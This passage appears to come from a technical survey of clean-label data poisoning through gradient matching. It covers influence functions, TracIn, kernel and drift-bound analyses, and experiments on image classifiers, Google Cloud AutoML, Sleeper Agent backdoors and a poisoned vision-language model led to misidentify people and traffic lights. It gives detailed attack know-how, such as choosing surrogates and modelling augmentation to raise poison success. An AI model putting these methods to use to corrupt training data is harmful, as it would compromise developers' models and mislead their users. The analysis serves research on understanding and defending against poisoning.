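The adversarial gradient is also constant, at $(1, 1)$, so moving from the origin to $\theta$ changes the adversarial loss by $\theta_1 + \theta_2$.

At the origin the clean gradient is zero, so the full training gradient is just $w(-1, 2)$. Its alignment with the adversarial gradient is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. A first step of size $\alpha$ moves the parameters to $\alpha w(1, -2)$ and lowers the adversarial loss by $\alpha w$.

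Training converges where the full gradient vanishes, which requires $\theta_1 = w$ and $\theta_2 = -0.02w$. There the adversarial loss is $0.98w$ higher than at the start. With a step size of 0.005, the run goes as follows:

| Step | $\theta_1 / w$ | $\theta_2 / w$ | Alignment of the full training gradient | Change in adversarial loss, divided by $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
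| 1 | 0.0050 | −0.0100 | 0.00 | −0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0100 | −0.0150 | −0.31 | −0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.0149 | −0.0175 | −0.51 | −0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0199 | −0.0188 | −0.61 | +0.0011 |
| 100 | 0.3942 | −0.0200 | −0.71 | +0.3742 |
| Limit | 1 | −0.02 | −0.71 | +0.98 |

The poisons help the attacker in the steep direction and hurt the attacker in the flat one. At first the help is twice as large as the harm. But the clean loss rises so sharply in the steep direction that the parameters stop after moving $0.02w$, while in the flat direction they keep moving until they have moved $w$.

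The alignment between the poisons' gradient and the adversarial gradient stays at 0.32 throughout, because neither gradient changes. The clean gradient starts at zero and grows as the poisons push the model away from the clean optimum. An attacker who monitored only the poisons' gradient would not notice the reversal.

### The first step and the end point

The same calculation works for any clean loss that is close to quadratic near its minimum. Let $H$ be its matrix of second derivatives there, and suppose all the curvatures are positive. The first step moves the parameters by $-\alpha w\, g_{\text{poi}}$. At convergence, the pull of the poisons, $w\,g_{\text{poi}}$, balances the clean gradient, which is $H$ times the displacement, so the parameters have moved by $-w H^{-1} g_{\text{poi}}$. To first order in $w$, the changes in the adversarial loss are

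$$\text{after one step: } -\alpha w\,\langle g_{\text{adv}}, g_{\text{poi}}\rangle, \qquad \text{at convergence: } -w\, g_{\text{adv}}^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{poi}}.$$

The first step depends on the plain inner product of the two gradients, but the end point depends on an inner product weighted by the inverse curvature matrix, which divides each direction's contribution by its curvature. In the example, the plain product is $-1 + 2 = 1$ and the weighted one is $-1 + 0.02 = -0.98$.

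With the poison gradient $(1, -2)$, both signs flip, so the first step raises the adversarial loss but the end point lowers it by $0.98w$. An attacker who judged poisons by the first step would therefore discard effective ones.

How strong must the initial alignment be to rule out a reversal? Multiplying a vector by $H^{-1}$ can turn it by an angle whose sine is at most $(r-1)/(r+1)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The end point is therefore certain to favour the attacker if

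$$\cos\gamma > \frac{r-1}{r+1},$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle between the poisons' gradient and the adversarial gradient at the start. For $r = 10$ the threshold is 0.82, and for $r = 100$ it is 0.98. Below the threshold some pairs of gradients reverse and others do not. An alignment of exactly 1 is always safe in this setting, because $g^\top H^{-1} g$ is positive for any nonzero $g$ when all curvatures are positive.

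Most training runs stop somewhere between the first step and convergence. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, derive the same shift of the optimum, $-wH^{-1}g$ to first order, and describe the stages before it with a filter. After training time $T$ (the step size times the number of steps, for small steps), a direction with curvature $\lambda$ contributes to the displacement with the factor

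$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}.$$

When $\lambda T$ is small, this is close to $T$, which is the same for every direction, so the first-step rule applies. When $\lambda T$ is large, it is close to $1/\lambda$, as in the end-point rule. A network can therefore be at the end point in its steep directions while it is barely past the first step in its flat ones. In the two-parameter example, the filter predicts that the attacker's gain turns into a loss at $T \approx 0.016$, between the third and fourth steps of the table.

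Halder and colleagues also estimated the curvatures of a language model with 168 million parameters and found a long tail of nearly flat directions, though they mark part of the estimate as numerically unreliable. If that is typical, the ratio $r$ is huge and the threshold above gives almost no protection, but training also ends long before the flattest directions have had their full effect. Their experiments do not show which effect is stronger for a targeted attack, because the researchers measured how poisoning worsens a model's predictions on ordinary text.

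### Influence functions and TracIn

Both rules have counterparts in research on how individual training samples shape a model's predictions. The end-point rule is an *influence function*, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to modern machine learning. They ask how the loss on a test sample $z_{\text{test}}$ would change if a training sample $z$ counted slightly more. For a model at the minimum $\hat\theta$ of its training loss, the rate of change is

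$$-\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}}; \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z; \hat\theta).$$

This is the end-point rule when the test sample is the target with the adversarial label and the training sample is a poison. Koh and Liang describe the inverse curvature matrix as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. A sample moves the model furthest in directions that raise the loss on the other samples only slightly.

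Leaving this matrix out also changes the answer on real data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed every training image's influence on a test image of a 7. Without the inverse curvature matrix, every training 7 appeared to help and every 1 to harm. With the matrix, many of the harmful images were 7s, whose presence in the training set made the model less sure that the test image was a 7.

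Koh and Liang predicted how removing a single training image would change the test loss, then checked by removing the image and retraining. For a logistic regression on all ten digits, the predictions closely matched the actual changes. The derivation requires a strictly convex loss and a model at its minimum, and a deep network usually satisfies neither. For a convolutional network they therefore used a convex approximation of the loss around the trained parameters, and the predictions were still informative. However, they started each retraining run from the already trained parameters, so this check provides little evidence about a victim who trains from scratch.

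The gradient-matching objective contains no $H^{-1}$ and scores poisons by the first-step rule. It takes much less compute because it needs no information about curvature, but the score can have the wrong sign for the end point.

*TracIn* instead adds up first-step effects along the whole run. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the observation that the total fall in a test loss is the sum of its falls at each step. Applied to the adversarial loss and full gradient descent, their first-order approximation becomes

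$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_0) - L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_K) \approx \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \alpha_k\,\langle g_{\text{adv},k},\, g_{\text{tr},k}\rangle.$$

This formula agrees with the end-point rule even though it contains only plain inner products. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the training gradient by $1 - \alpha\lambda$. If the step size is small enough for training to converge, summing $\alpha(1-\alpha\lambda)^k$ over all steps gives the inverse curvature, $1/\lambda$. This requires recomputing the gradients at every step.

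TracIn can also split the total among the training samples, but its split differs from that of influence functions. After 100 steps of the quadratic example, it attributes a $0.5w$ drop in adversarial loss to the poisons and a $0.874w$ rise to the clean data. Their sum, a rise of $0.374w$, is correct. But the clean data raised the adversarial loss only because the poisons had moved the model, and without the poisons it would not have risen at all. A large TracIn score for a poison therefore does not mean that the attacker gained by adding it.

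Garima and colleagues tested the first-order approximation on a small network for handwritten digits. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978 over individual training steps and 100 random test images. For these experiments they lowered the learning rate and enlarged the batches, which helps the approximation hold.

Computing every term of the sum requires replaying the run, so the practical version of TracIn uses a few *checkpoints*, copies of the parameters saved during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, warns that this can make the estimate less accurate. Garima and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of CIFAR-10 and ranked the training images by their influence on their own loss, which should put mislabelled images near the top. At the 30th checkpoint, the top of the ranking contained more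 mislabelled deer and frogs, and at the 150th it contained more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learns different classes at different times. On the handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training predicted the full sum better than the last one, since gradients are small by the end. The same problem could affect gradient matching, which also relies on one late parameter vector, although the adversarial gradient there is usually large because a clean model gives the adversarial label a low probability.

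### When the kernel stays fixed

The drift is easier to follow in the network's outputs than in its parameters. Consider a two-class network with a single output $f(x)$, where a higher output means a higher probability of class 1, "Labrador". The *neural tangent kernel* measures how similar two inputs are to the network by comparing the gradients of their outputs:

$$K(x, x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f(x),\, \nabla_\theta f(x')\rangle.$$

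If $K$ is large and positive, a small step that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other. $K$ changes during training in most networks, but it is constant in a linear model and hardly changes in extremely wide networks with suitably scaled parameters.

Let $y_i$ be the label of training sample $i$, 0 or 1, and $m_{i,k}$ the predicted probability of class 1 at step $k$. The cross-entropy gradient for the sample is $-(y_i - m_{i,k})\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$. One step of gradient descent therefore moves the target's output by

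$$f_{k+1}(x^t) - f_k(x^t) \approx \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K(x^t, x_i)\,(y_i - m_{i,k}).$$

Each sample changes the target's output by the sample's similarity to the target times the sample's remaining error. The adversarial loss falls whenever the target's output rises.

A poison labelled "Labrador" always has a positive remaining error, $1 - m_{i,k}$. If its kernel similarity to the target is positive and the kernel stays fixed, the poison pushes the target towards "Labrador" at every step, though the push can weaken. Clean otter photographs that resemble the target push it the other way. The combined push from the full training gradient can therefore still change sign, because the network may fit the poisons before it fits the otter photographs.

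Suppose the loss is half the squared error and there is one poison and one otter, with zero similarity to each other. The poison's similarity is 2 to the target and 10 to itself. The otter's is 1 to both. The poison's error starts at $+1$ and the otter's at $-1$. At first the target's output rises at a rate proportional to $2 - 1 = 1$. But a sample's similarity to itself sets how fast the network fits it, so the poison's error shrinks ten times as fast as the otter's. Over the whole run the poison raises the target's output by $2/10 = 0.2$ and the otter lowers it by $1/1 = 1$, so the target ends up 0.8 further from the adversarial label than it started.

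The digit experiment fits the same pattern. For logistic regression, the kernel is the inner product of two images' pixels, which is never negative because pixel values are never negative. Every training 7 therefore pushes the prediction for the test 7 toward the correct label at every step, but many training 7s still make the final prediction worse.

If the attacker could change pixels without limit, the best poison would be a mislabelled copy of the target. Its gradient would match the target's throughout the run, and its similarity to the target would be the squared length of $\nabla_\theta f(x^t)$, which is never negative, whatever the parameters. Geiping and colleagues use this limiting case to explain why alignment found at one parameter vector may carry over to others. Under a tight pixel limit, the poison's similarity to the target depends on features that the network may learn late,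 or discard. A real network's kernel changes during training, and the fixed-kernel calculation does not predict by how much.

### A bound for a finite run

Jian and Yang allow the gradients to change but limit how fast. Their Theorem 2 concerns the same preference margin as their one-step bound, written $V$ here, which is positive while the model on average prefers the correct answers. The victim takes $H$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ on the full training loss. The theorem follows the inner product

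$$A(\theta) = \langle \nabla V(\theta),\, \nabla L(\theta)\rangle,$$

with the value $A_0$ at the start. Jian and Yang call it the gradient alignment, but they don't divide by the lengths, so it is not a cosine.

They make three assumptions. The margin is smooth with constant $M$, the training gradient never exceeds a length $G$ during the run, and $A$ changes by at most $D$ per unit of distance that the parameters travel. After $h$ steps the parameters have travelled at most $\alpha G h$, so the inner product is still at least $A_0 - \alpha D G h$. Substituting this into the descent inequality for each step and adding up gives

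$$V(\theta_H) \le V(\theta_0) - H\alpha\,(A_0 - \varepsilon_H), \qquad \varepsilon_H = \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[D G (H-1) + M G^2\Big].$$

The term $\varepsilon_H$ is the *drift penalty*. Its first part accounts for the loss of alignment and grows with the length of the run, and its second part is the usual penalty for curvature.

The quadratic example shows how conservative the bound is when applied to the adversarial loss instead of the margin. In this example, $A_0 = w$, $M = 0$, $D \approx 100$ and $G = \sqrt5\,w$. At a step size of 0.005, the theorem guarantees that the adversarial loss is below its starting value after each of the first two steps, but it actually stays below for three.

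For the model to prefer the attacker's answer, the margin must become negative. The theorem guarantees this after $H$ steps if

$$A_0 > \kappa(H) = \frac{V(\theta_0)}{H\alpha} + \varepsilon_H.$$

A short run leaves too little time to overcome the initial margin, and a long run allows too much drift. Treating $H$ as a continuous number, Jian and Yang find the least demanding length and the alignment it requires:

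$$H^* = \frac1\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2V(\theta_0)}{DG}}, \qquad \kappa^* = \sqrt{2DG\,V(\theta_0)} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,(MG^2 - DG).$$

For $V(\theta_0) = 0.5$, $D = G = M = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the best length is 100 steps and the minimum initial inner product is 1. If the attacker achieves $A_0 = 1.2$, the bound implies a margin of −0.2 or lower after 100 steps. It guarantees a negative margin only from step 54 to step 186. After that, the margin might remain negative, but the worst drift that the assumptions allow would have undone the attack.

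Corollary 3 turns the required alignment into a number of poisons. Let $\psi_c$ and $\psi_p$ be the average inner products between the margin's gradient and the training gradients of the clean samples and of the poisons, at the start of training. Let $\rho$ be the number of poisons divided by the number of clean samples, so that the poison share is $\rho/(1+\rho)$. Then $A_0$ is the average of $\psi_c$ and $\psi_p$ in those proportions. If the clean data alone falls short of the threshold $\kappa$, the condition $A_0 > \kappa$ holds exactly when

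$$\psi_p > \kappa \quad\text{and}\quad \rho > \frac{\kappa - \psi_c}{\psi_p - \kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 1$, neutral clean data ($\psi_c = 0$) and $\psi_p = 51$, the attacker needs more than 2 poisons per 100 clean samples. If the clean data works against the attacker with $\psi_c = -0.5$, the attacker needs more than 3 per 100. No number of poisons is enough if $\psi_p$ is below 1. This calculation holds $\kappa$ fixed, although adding poisons changes the training loss and may therefore change $D$ and $G$.

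### The preference-poisoning experiment

Jian and Yang tested their attack on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. They tried to make it identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden, call red cars blue, and call red traffic lights green. The victim trained the model for two epochs (passes through the data) on about 12,000 clean preference pairs plus the poisons. For the Trump task, the poisons were photographs of Biden with a correct preference for the answer "Biden". The attacker changed only their pixels, by at most 8 out of 255. The poison rate was 5% for the car task and 2% for the other two.

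The table gives attack success on 200 unseen target images per task, averaged over three runs. The attacks target whole categories of images, such as photographs of Trump, rather than a single chosen picture.

| Training data | Trump as Biden | Red car as blue | Red light as green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Poisons with random perturbations | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
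| Poisons with optimised perturbations | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Target images with flipped preferences | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

The random perturbations had the same size limit and almost no effect, so the direction of the perturbation explains the result, rather than the extra Biden photographs or pixel noise. In the label-flipping control, the attacker used unaltered target images and swapped the better and worse answers, which is close to inserting the mislabelled target. The correctly labelled poisons came within about four percentage points of this control on every task and slightly exceeded it on the cars.

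These results support the mechanism, but they do not test Theorem 2. Jian and Yang report no values for $D$, $M$ or $G$, so readers cannot compute the drift penalty for these runs or tell whether the initial alignment exceeded the threshold. The theorem also assumes gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW.

Jian and Yang found that, on the car task, the first-order prediction closely matched the fall in the margin after one gradient descent step on all the data. They also computed each poison's inner product with the margin's gradient before and after training, and the values fell in all three tasks. They conclude that the model had absorbed the poisons' signal. The kernel account suggests the same, since a sample the model has fitted has little remaining error and so has little further effect on the model. But the inner product is the remaining error multiplied by the match between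 gradients, so its fall does not show whether the gradients' directions had also drifted apart.

In a longer, five-epoch run with an 8% poison rate, attack success on the Trump and traffic-light tasks was high by the second epoch and then stayed stable. On the car task, it peaked at the second epoch and then declined moderately. A partial reversal like the one in the quadratic example would produce such a decline, but so would other causes. The paper does not report the alignment at each epoch.

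### Alignment measured epoch by epoch

Geiping and colleagues made that measurement for image classification. They trained two copies of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, one on poisoned data and one on clean data. For each mini-batch they computed the cosine between the adversarial gradient and the gradient of the whole batch, and they plotted the average for each epoch. Because the batches contain both clean and poisoned samples, the plot shows the alignment of the full training gradient, not just that of the poisons.

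The average alignment was positive for both networks early in training. It stayed positive throughout for the poisoned network but later turned negative for the clean one, so ordinary training was then pushing the target away from the adversarial label. The early values alone would therefore not be evidence of poisoning, and the effect of the poisons appears in the later epochs.

This is better evidence for lasting alignment than a high success rate, since it shows the proposed mechanism operating during an actual training run. But the average cosine can be positive while the adversarial loss rises. Suppose one batch has a cosine of 0.5 and a gradient of length 1, and another has a cosine of −0.2 and a gradient of length 4. The average cosine is 0.15. If the adversarial gradient has length 1 in both cases, the inner products are 0.5 and −0.8, so to first order the two steps together raise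 the adversarial loss. A plot of summed inner products, as in TracIn, would have avoided this ambiguity.

The plot also covers only one poisoned network, and no finite run could show that the alignment continues forever, as Proposition 1 requires. If the victim stops after a set number of epochs, the sum of the inner products up to that point matters more, and it can favour the attacker even if the alignment would later have reversed.

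## Poisons made on one model and used to train another

The victim has not trained their network yet, so the attacker cannot measure gradient alignment on it and instead chooses the perturbations using their own network, the *surrogate model*. The *victim model* starts from different random parameters, is trained on the data in a different order and may have a different architecture. Even if the gradients stay aligned throughout the surrogate's training, they may not align during the victim's.

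### How alignment could carry over

A gradient has one entry per parameter, so nobody can compute the cosine between gradients from two different architectures. What can carry over is the relation between two images within each network. In the two-class network of the previous section, the gradient for any image $x$ labelled "Labrador" is a negative multiple of $\nabla_\theta f(x)$, so the alignment between the gradient of a single poison $x_p$ and the adversarial gradient is

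$$\cos\gamma = \frac{K(x^t, x_p)}{\sqrt{K(x^t, x^t)\,K(x_p, x_p)}},$$

where $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. The surrogate and the victim have different kernels. The attacker raises this ratio on the surrogate, but the poison pushes the victim in the right direction only if the ratio is also positive under the victim's kernel.

The two models' gradients are likely to agree somewhat, since networks trained on the same pictures probably learn many of the same patterns. Geiping and colleagues point to a 2019 study by Demontis and colleagues of *evasion attacks*, which alter the test image instead of the training data. Those attacks lost less of their effect when moved between models whose gradients were more closely aligned. But those gradients were taken with respect to pixels, which have the same form for every architecture, so the finding is only indirect evidence about gradients with respect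 to parameters.

Optimising a poison on one network can make it transfer less well to others, as a small example shows. Suppose that each network computes three fixed features of an image and trains only a linear output on top of them. The gradient for an image is then proportional to its three feature values. Two of the features, "dog shape" and "water", are the same in every network. The third is a fine texture that differs between networks. The target has values $(0, 1, 2)$ in every network, an unaltered Labrador has $(1, 0, 0)$, and the pixel limit lets the attacker raise one feature by 1.

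On the surrogate, raising the texture gives the poison the values $(1, 0, 1)$ and an alignment of 0.63. Raising the water feature gives $(1, 1, 0)$ and an alignment of 0.32, so the attacker chooses the texture. But the victim's third feature is a different texture, so the poison's values on the victim are still $(1, 0, 0)$ and its alignment is 0. Raising the water feature would have given an alignment of 0.32 on the victim as well.

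If the attacker averages the alignment over three surrogates with different textures, the water feature scores 0.32 and each texture scores 0.21, so the attacker correctly chooses the water feature. If all three surrogates share a texture, perhaps because they share an architecture, the texture still scores higher and averaging doesn't help.

### Random starts, crops and flips

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues separated two of the differences between surrogate and victim. They drew ten random pairs of target and adversarial label, made one set of poisons for each pair on a single ResNet-18, and trained eight new ResNet-18s on each poisoned dataset. Poisons made up 1% of each dataset, and pixel values could shift by up to 16.

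When the victims trained on the images as they were, all 80 gave the target the adversarial label, so different random parameters and a different data order did not break the attack. When the victims applied *data augmentation*, the usual random crops and flips, success fell to 32.5%. The standard error across the ten cases was 12 points, so the poisons worked much better for some targets than for others.

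The victim's data augmentation helps explain the drop. Each time an image came up, the training routine padded it by 4 pixels on every side, cropped it at random to its original size, and mirrored the result half the time. With 81 crop positions and two orientations, each poison has 162 versions. In a run of 40 epochs, the victim therefore trains on each poison exactly as the attacker optimised it only 0.25 times on average. In the other versions the perturbation is shifted or mirrored, and a finely tuned pixel pattern may do little for the alignment once it has moved.

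The attacker can prepare for this by randomly cropping and flipping the poisons while optimising them, so that they work well on average over many versions. This raised the success rate to 91.25%, or 73 of 80 victims. The method averages over versions of an image in the same way that the example averages over three surrogate networks.

A fourth entry in the same comparison is hard to interpret. An ensemble of eight surrogates, without modelled augmentation, achieved 78.75%. If these victims did not augment their data, as the table indicates, eight surrogates did worse than one. But the table's caption describes modelled augmentation as a replacement for a large ensemble, which makes sense only if these victims did augment. The second reading seems more likely, and it would mean that poisons that work on many networks also work better against crops and flips.

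A random start matters more when the poisons are weaker. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) tested *MetaPoison*, an earlier attack on networks trained from scratch, on a single target, a photograph of a bird that the attacker wanted the network to label "dog". They trained 72 networks with different random seeds at each of three poison shares. With no poisons, every network classified the bird correctly, and with a share of 5% nearly all of them called it a dog. At 0.5%, some called it a dog and others did not, although they had the same architecture and the same poisons. Near that share, the seed decides whether the attack succeeds, so a success rate is partly a probability over the victim's random choices.

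### Transfer to other architectures

Geiping and colleagues also ran their attack on Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, which fixes 100 combinations of target and poisons on CIFAR-10. The poison share was again 1%, but pixel values could change by at most 8. The columns show the attack's success on three victim architectures.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
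| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

The poisons made on a single ResNet-18 kept most of their effect on MobileNet-V2 but lost most of it on VGG11. Like ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers, while VGG11 has none.

The ensemble results fit the texture example. Adding three more ResNet-18s to the surrogates did not improve success on VGG11, but including two VGG11s raised it from 8% to 35%. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so its standard error is at most 5 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain that rise, though it could explain the difference between 45% and 55%. Because the mixed ensemble contained every architecture that the victims used, it shows that one set of poisons can work on several known architectures, but not how well such poisons would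 work on an unfamiliar one.

Huang and colleagues tested poisons on architectures other than the one used to make them, and found that success depended on which architecture the poisons were made on. Poisons made on ResNet20, a small residual network, succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other architectures, including VGG13. Poisons made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. The VGG13 in these tests lacked *batch normalisation*, which rescales a layer's values within each mini-batch. Huang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation may keep poisons from fitting the surrogate too closely.

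The high success of ResNet20 poisons on VGG13 and the 8% on VGG11 come from different experimental setups. Huang and colleagues used a different attack with many surrogates, allowed slight colour changes on top of the pixel changes, and by default trained victims without augmentation. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so neither result describes transfer from residual networks to VGG networks in general.

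### ImageNet and a commercial service

ImageNet, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is a harder test than CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues downloaded pretrained surrogates, so they didn't have to train an ImageNet classifier to make the poisons. They tested ten targets and trained one new victim for each. When they poisoned 0.05% of the training images and changed each pixel value by at most 8, the attack succeeded on ResNet-18 in 80% of cases.

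The poisons all come from one class, and as Huang and colleagues point out, a single class makes up only 0.1% of a dataset with 1,000 equal classes. An attacker who poisons 0.05% of the dataset therefore alters about half of the Labrador images, and at 0.1% nearly all of them.

The surrogate and the victim don't need to train on exactly the same images. In another ImageNet test, the victims trained on a random half of the data, poisons included, and the surrogate trained on a separately drawn random half. Four of five attacks still succeeded, and three of five did when each model kept only 30% of the data. The attack therefore doesn't depend on knowing the whole training set, though five runs are too few to estimate how much missing data lowers its success rate.

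Both groups also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier on data a customer uploads without revealing the architecture or training routine. Huang and colleagues uploaded versions of CIFAR-10 that they had poisoned using ResNet20. They trained 20 models, two for each of ten targets, and the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time when 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to a concealed system, with the otter as the only target. They had made the poisons on a ResNet-18, poisoning 0.1% of the images and changing pixel values by up to 32, four times the limit in their original otter example. "Labrador retriever" was among the model's five most probable labels for the otter in all five training runs, but it was the top label in only one, which is the only run that counts as a success. The other four suggest that the poisons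 changed the probabilities the model assigned to the target's labels without changing the top label. One success in five runs is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 70%, so the test shows that the attack can work on a concealed system but gives little evidence of how often it does.

### Four assumptions about the victim's path

The attacks behind these results differ in how they estimate the parameters the victim's model will pass through during training. Basic gradient matching uses one fixed surrogate. MetaPoison uses an ensemble and simulates a few training steps ahead. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) uses gradient matching but retrains the surrogate while optimising the poisons. The metagradient method of Engstrom and colleagues differentiates through an entire training run.

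| Approach | Where the attacker computes gradients | What has to be true of the victim |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed surrogate | At one trained parameter vector | Poisons aligned there are also aligned along the victim's path |
| Ensemble with look-ahead | At many stages of training, plus a few further steps | The path resembles those stages, and a few steps predict the effect of many |
| Retrained surrogate | At parameters that the current poisons have already influenced | The poisons influence the victim in a similar way |
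| Derivative through training | At every step of a complete run | A small change to the poisons has a similar effect on the victim's run |

The fixed surrogate relies on the strongest guess, yet it succeeded on all 80 CIFAR-10 victims trained without augmentation. In a separate test with the looser pixel limit of 16, Geiping and colleagues found that training the surrogate for 20 epochs could be enough. With a limit of 8, success kept rising with longer training. A tighter limit leaves the attacker fewer usable perturbations, so it makes sense that the choice of parameter vector then matters more.

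In contrast, Huang and colleagues found that poisons made on a single surrogate overfitted to its parameters at one epoch and failed to steer newly initialised networks. They therefore used 24 surrogates, each at a different epoch, and restarted each one from new random parameters once it had trained for a set time. The success rate rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at around 24. The benefit of restarting was less clear. The success rate was 60% with restarting and 51% when surrogates kept their original starting parameters. If each figure comes from 100 independent runs, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance.

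It is unclear why a single surrogate was enough for Geiping and colleagues but not for MetaPoison. They used a fully trained network, tried several random starting perturbations and kept the best set, and matched only the direction of the gradients. These differences suggest that a single surrogate failed in MetaPoison at least as much because of that attack's design as because of a general limit on how well poisons transfer between models.

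Another weakness of a fixed surrogate is that it was not trained on the poisons. A network trained on them may learn different features, which changes the gradients of both the poisons and the target. Retraining the surrogate on the current poisons accounts for this. Souri and colleagues developed the approach for a backdoor attack whose trigger never appears in the training images. According to their paper, it was the first such attack to work on networks trained from scratch, and it also worked on ImageNet and on victims whose architecture the attacker did not know. The attack combined retraining with deliberate selection of the images to poison, so its overall success does not show how much retraining contributed.

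Retraining would not prevent the reversal in the previous section's quadratic example, because the reversal comes from the clean data, which the gradient-matching objective leaves out.

### How far ahead the attacker looks

Unrolling includes the clean data in the calculation. Huang and colleagues train a surrogate for $K$ steps on clean data and poisons together, compute the adversarial loss at the end, and differentiate it with respect to the poisons' pixels. Unrolling one small step favours poisons whose gradient has a large inner product with the adversarial gradient, so gradient matching differs from one-step unrolling mainly in ignoring the length of the gradients.

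For more steps, suppose as before that the clean loss is quadratic with curvature matrix $H$, and that the adversarial gradient and the poisons' gradient are constant. Poisons with weight $w$ then change the adversarial loss after $K$ steps by

$$-\alpha w\; g_{\text{adv}}^\top \left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (I - \alpha H)^k\right] g_{\text{poi}}.$$

With $K = 1$, the formula is the first-step rule of the previous section. As $K$ grows, $\alpha$ times the sum approaches $H^{-1}$ and the formula approaches the end-point rule, provided the step size is small enough for training to converge. The number of unrolled steps therefore determines how fully the attacker accounts for the clean data counteracting the poisons.

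In the quadratic example, with a step size of 0.005, an attacker who looks ahead up to three steps would still favour the harmful poisons, while one who looks ahead four or more would reject them. Starting a two-step look-ahead from a later epoch would not help, because the formula doesn't depend on the starting point. An ensemble of surrogates at different epochs can correct for features that change during training, but a short look-ahead from each can still miss an effect that builds up slowly.

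Huang and colleagues found that looking ahead one step gave worse poisons, that results varied little between two and nine steps, and that twelve steps did slightly better. They chose two. If slow reversals had often ruined their attacks, longer look-aheads should have helped more. However, twelve steps is still very few compared with a full training run.

Their records of the optimisation also show that the short-term objective only loosely tracks the final result. Averaged over the surrogates, the adversarial loss after two steps fell from about 9 to about 4 during the first 25 updates of the poisons, then stopped falling. Their version of this loss is negative when the attack succeeds, so the poisons had not changed the target's label within two steps. Yet newly trained victims did misclassify the target, because small effects add up over a training run. The poisons also kept improving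 up to 200 updates, even though the loss on the surrogates had levelled off.

### Alignment as a stand-in for the exact problem

Alignment seems to be an adequate substitute for the attacker's real objective, since gradient matching did better than MetaPoison, which simulates training further ahead. When Geiping and colleagues tested both on ResNet-18 with a 1% poison share, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials with one surrogate, and MetaPoison in 42.5% with 24. They estimate that poisoning ImageNet would take over 500 GPU-days with MetaPoison and less than four GPU-hours with gradient matching, their own method.

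The comparison is not quite even, because Huang and colleagues had tuned MetaPoison for smaller pixel changes combined with colour changes. Still, it gives no evidence that a single-target attack most needs a longer look-ahead. The large gains in the experiments above came from preparing for crops and flips and from including the victim's architecture among the surrogates. Huang and colleagues also say that poisons must above all generalise to new networks, even if that means a less exact solution for any one network.

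Engstrom and colleagues used the derivative through training to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and did far more damage to overall accuracy than the best earlier attack. That earlier attack was Gradient Cancelling, which differs from gradient matching. It first finds a parameter vector that performs badly, then looks for poisons that make this vector a minimum of the training loss. But a deep network's training loss can have many minima, and nothing in the procedure leads the victim's training to the chosen one. The gap between the two results shows how much an attacker can lose by choosing the final parameters without accounting for how training would reach them.

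The attack by Engstrom and colleagues also had more freedom than a clean-label one, because it allowed any valid pixel values and optimised the labels too. An average loss over many images also depends less on the random seed than the loss on one target does. A fair test of alignment would give gradient matching and the exact derivative the same target, the same pixel limit and the same new victim models. Until someone runs that test, we won't know how much using alignment as a stand-in weakens the attack.

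Exact derivatives do not remove the problem of transfer either. Each derivative is exact only for the run that produced it, so Engstrom and colleagues trained a new network from a new random start, with reshuffled data, for every update of the poisons. MetaPoison restarts its surrogates for the same reason. Engstrom and colleagues also tested the poisons on a standard training routine, without the modifications that their derivatives needed. There the poisons lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, about 70% of the drop on the modified routine.

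## The number of poisons and the size of their gradients

The clean data can outweigh the poisons even when the poisons' gradient is perfectly aligned with the adversarial gradient, as in the one-parameter example with a 0.1% poison share. The outcome also depends on the number of poisons and the size of their gradients.

### When the poisons outweigh the clean data

Let $q = P/N$ be the poison share and $u = g_{\text{adv}}/\|g_{\text{adv}}\|$ the vector of length 1 that points along the adversarial gradient. The *contribution* of a gradient is its inner product with $u$. A positive contribution lowers the adversarial loss, to first order. The full training gradient contributes

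$$\langle u, g_{\text{tr}}\rangle = q\,\|g_{\text{poi}}\|\cos\gamma_{\text{poi}} + (1-q)\,\langle u, g_{\text{clean}}\rangle,$$

where $\gamma_{\text{poi}}$ is the angle between the poisons' gradient and the adversarial gradient. A small enough step lowers the adversarial loss if this sum is positive, which means that

$$\|g_{\text{poi}}\|\cos\gamma_{\text{poi}} > -\frac{1-q}{q}\,\langle u, g_{\text{clean}}\rangle.$$

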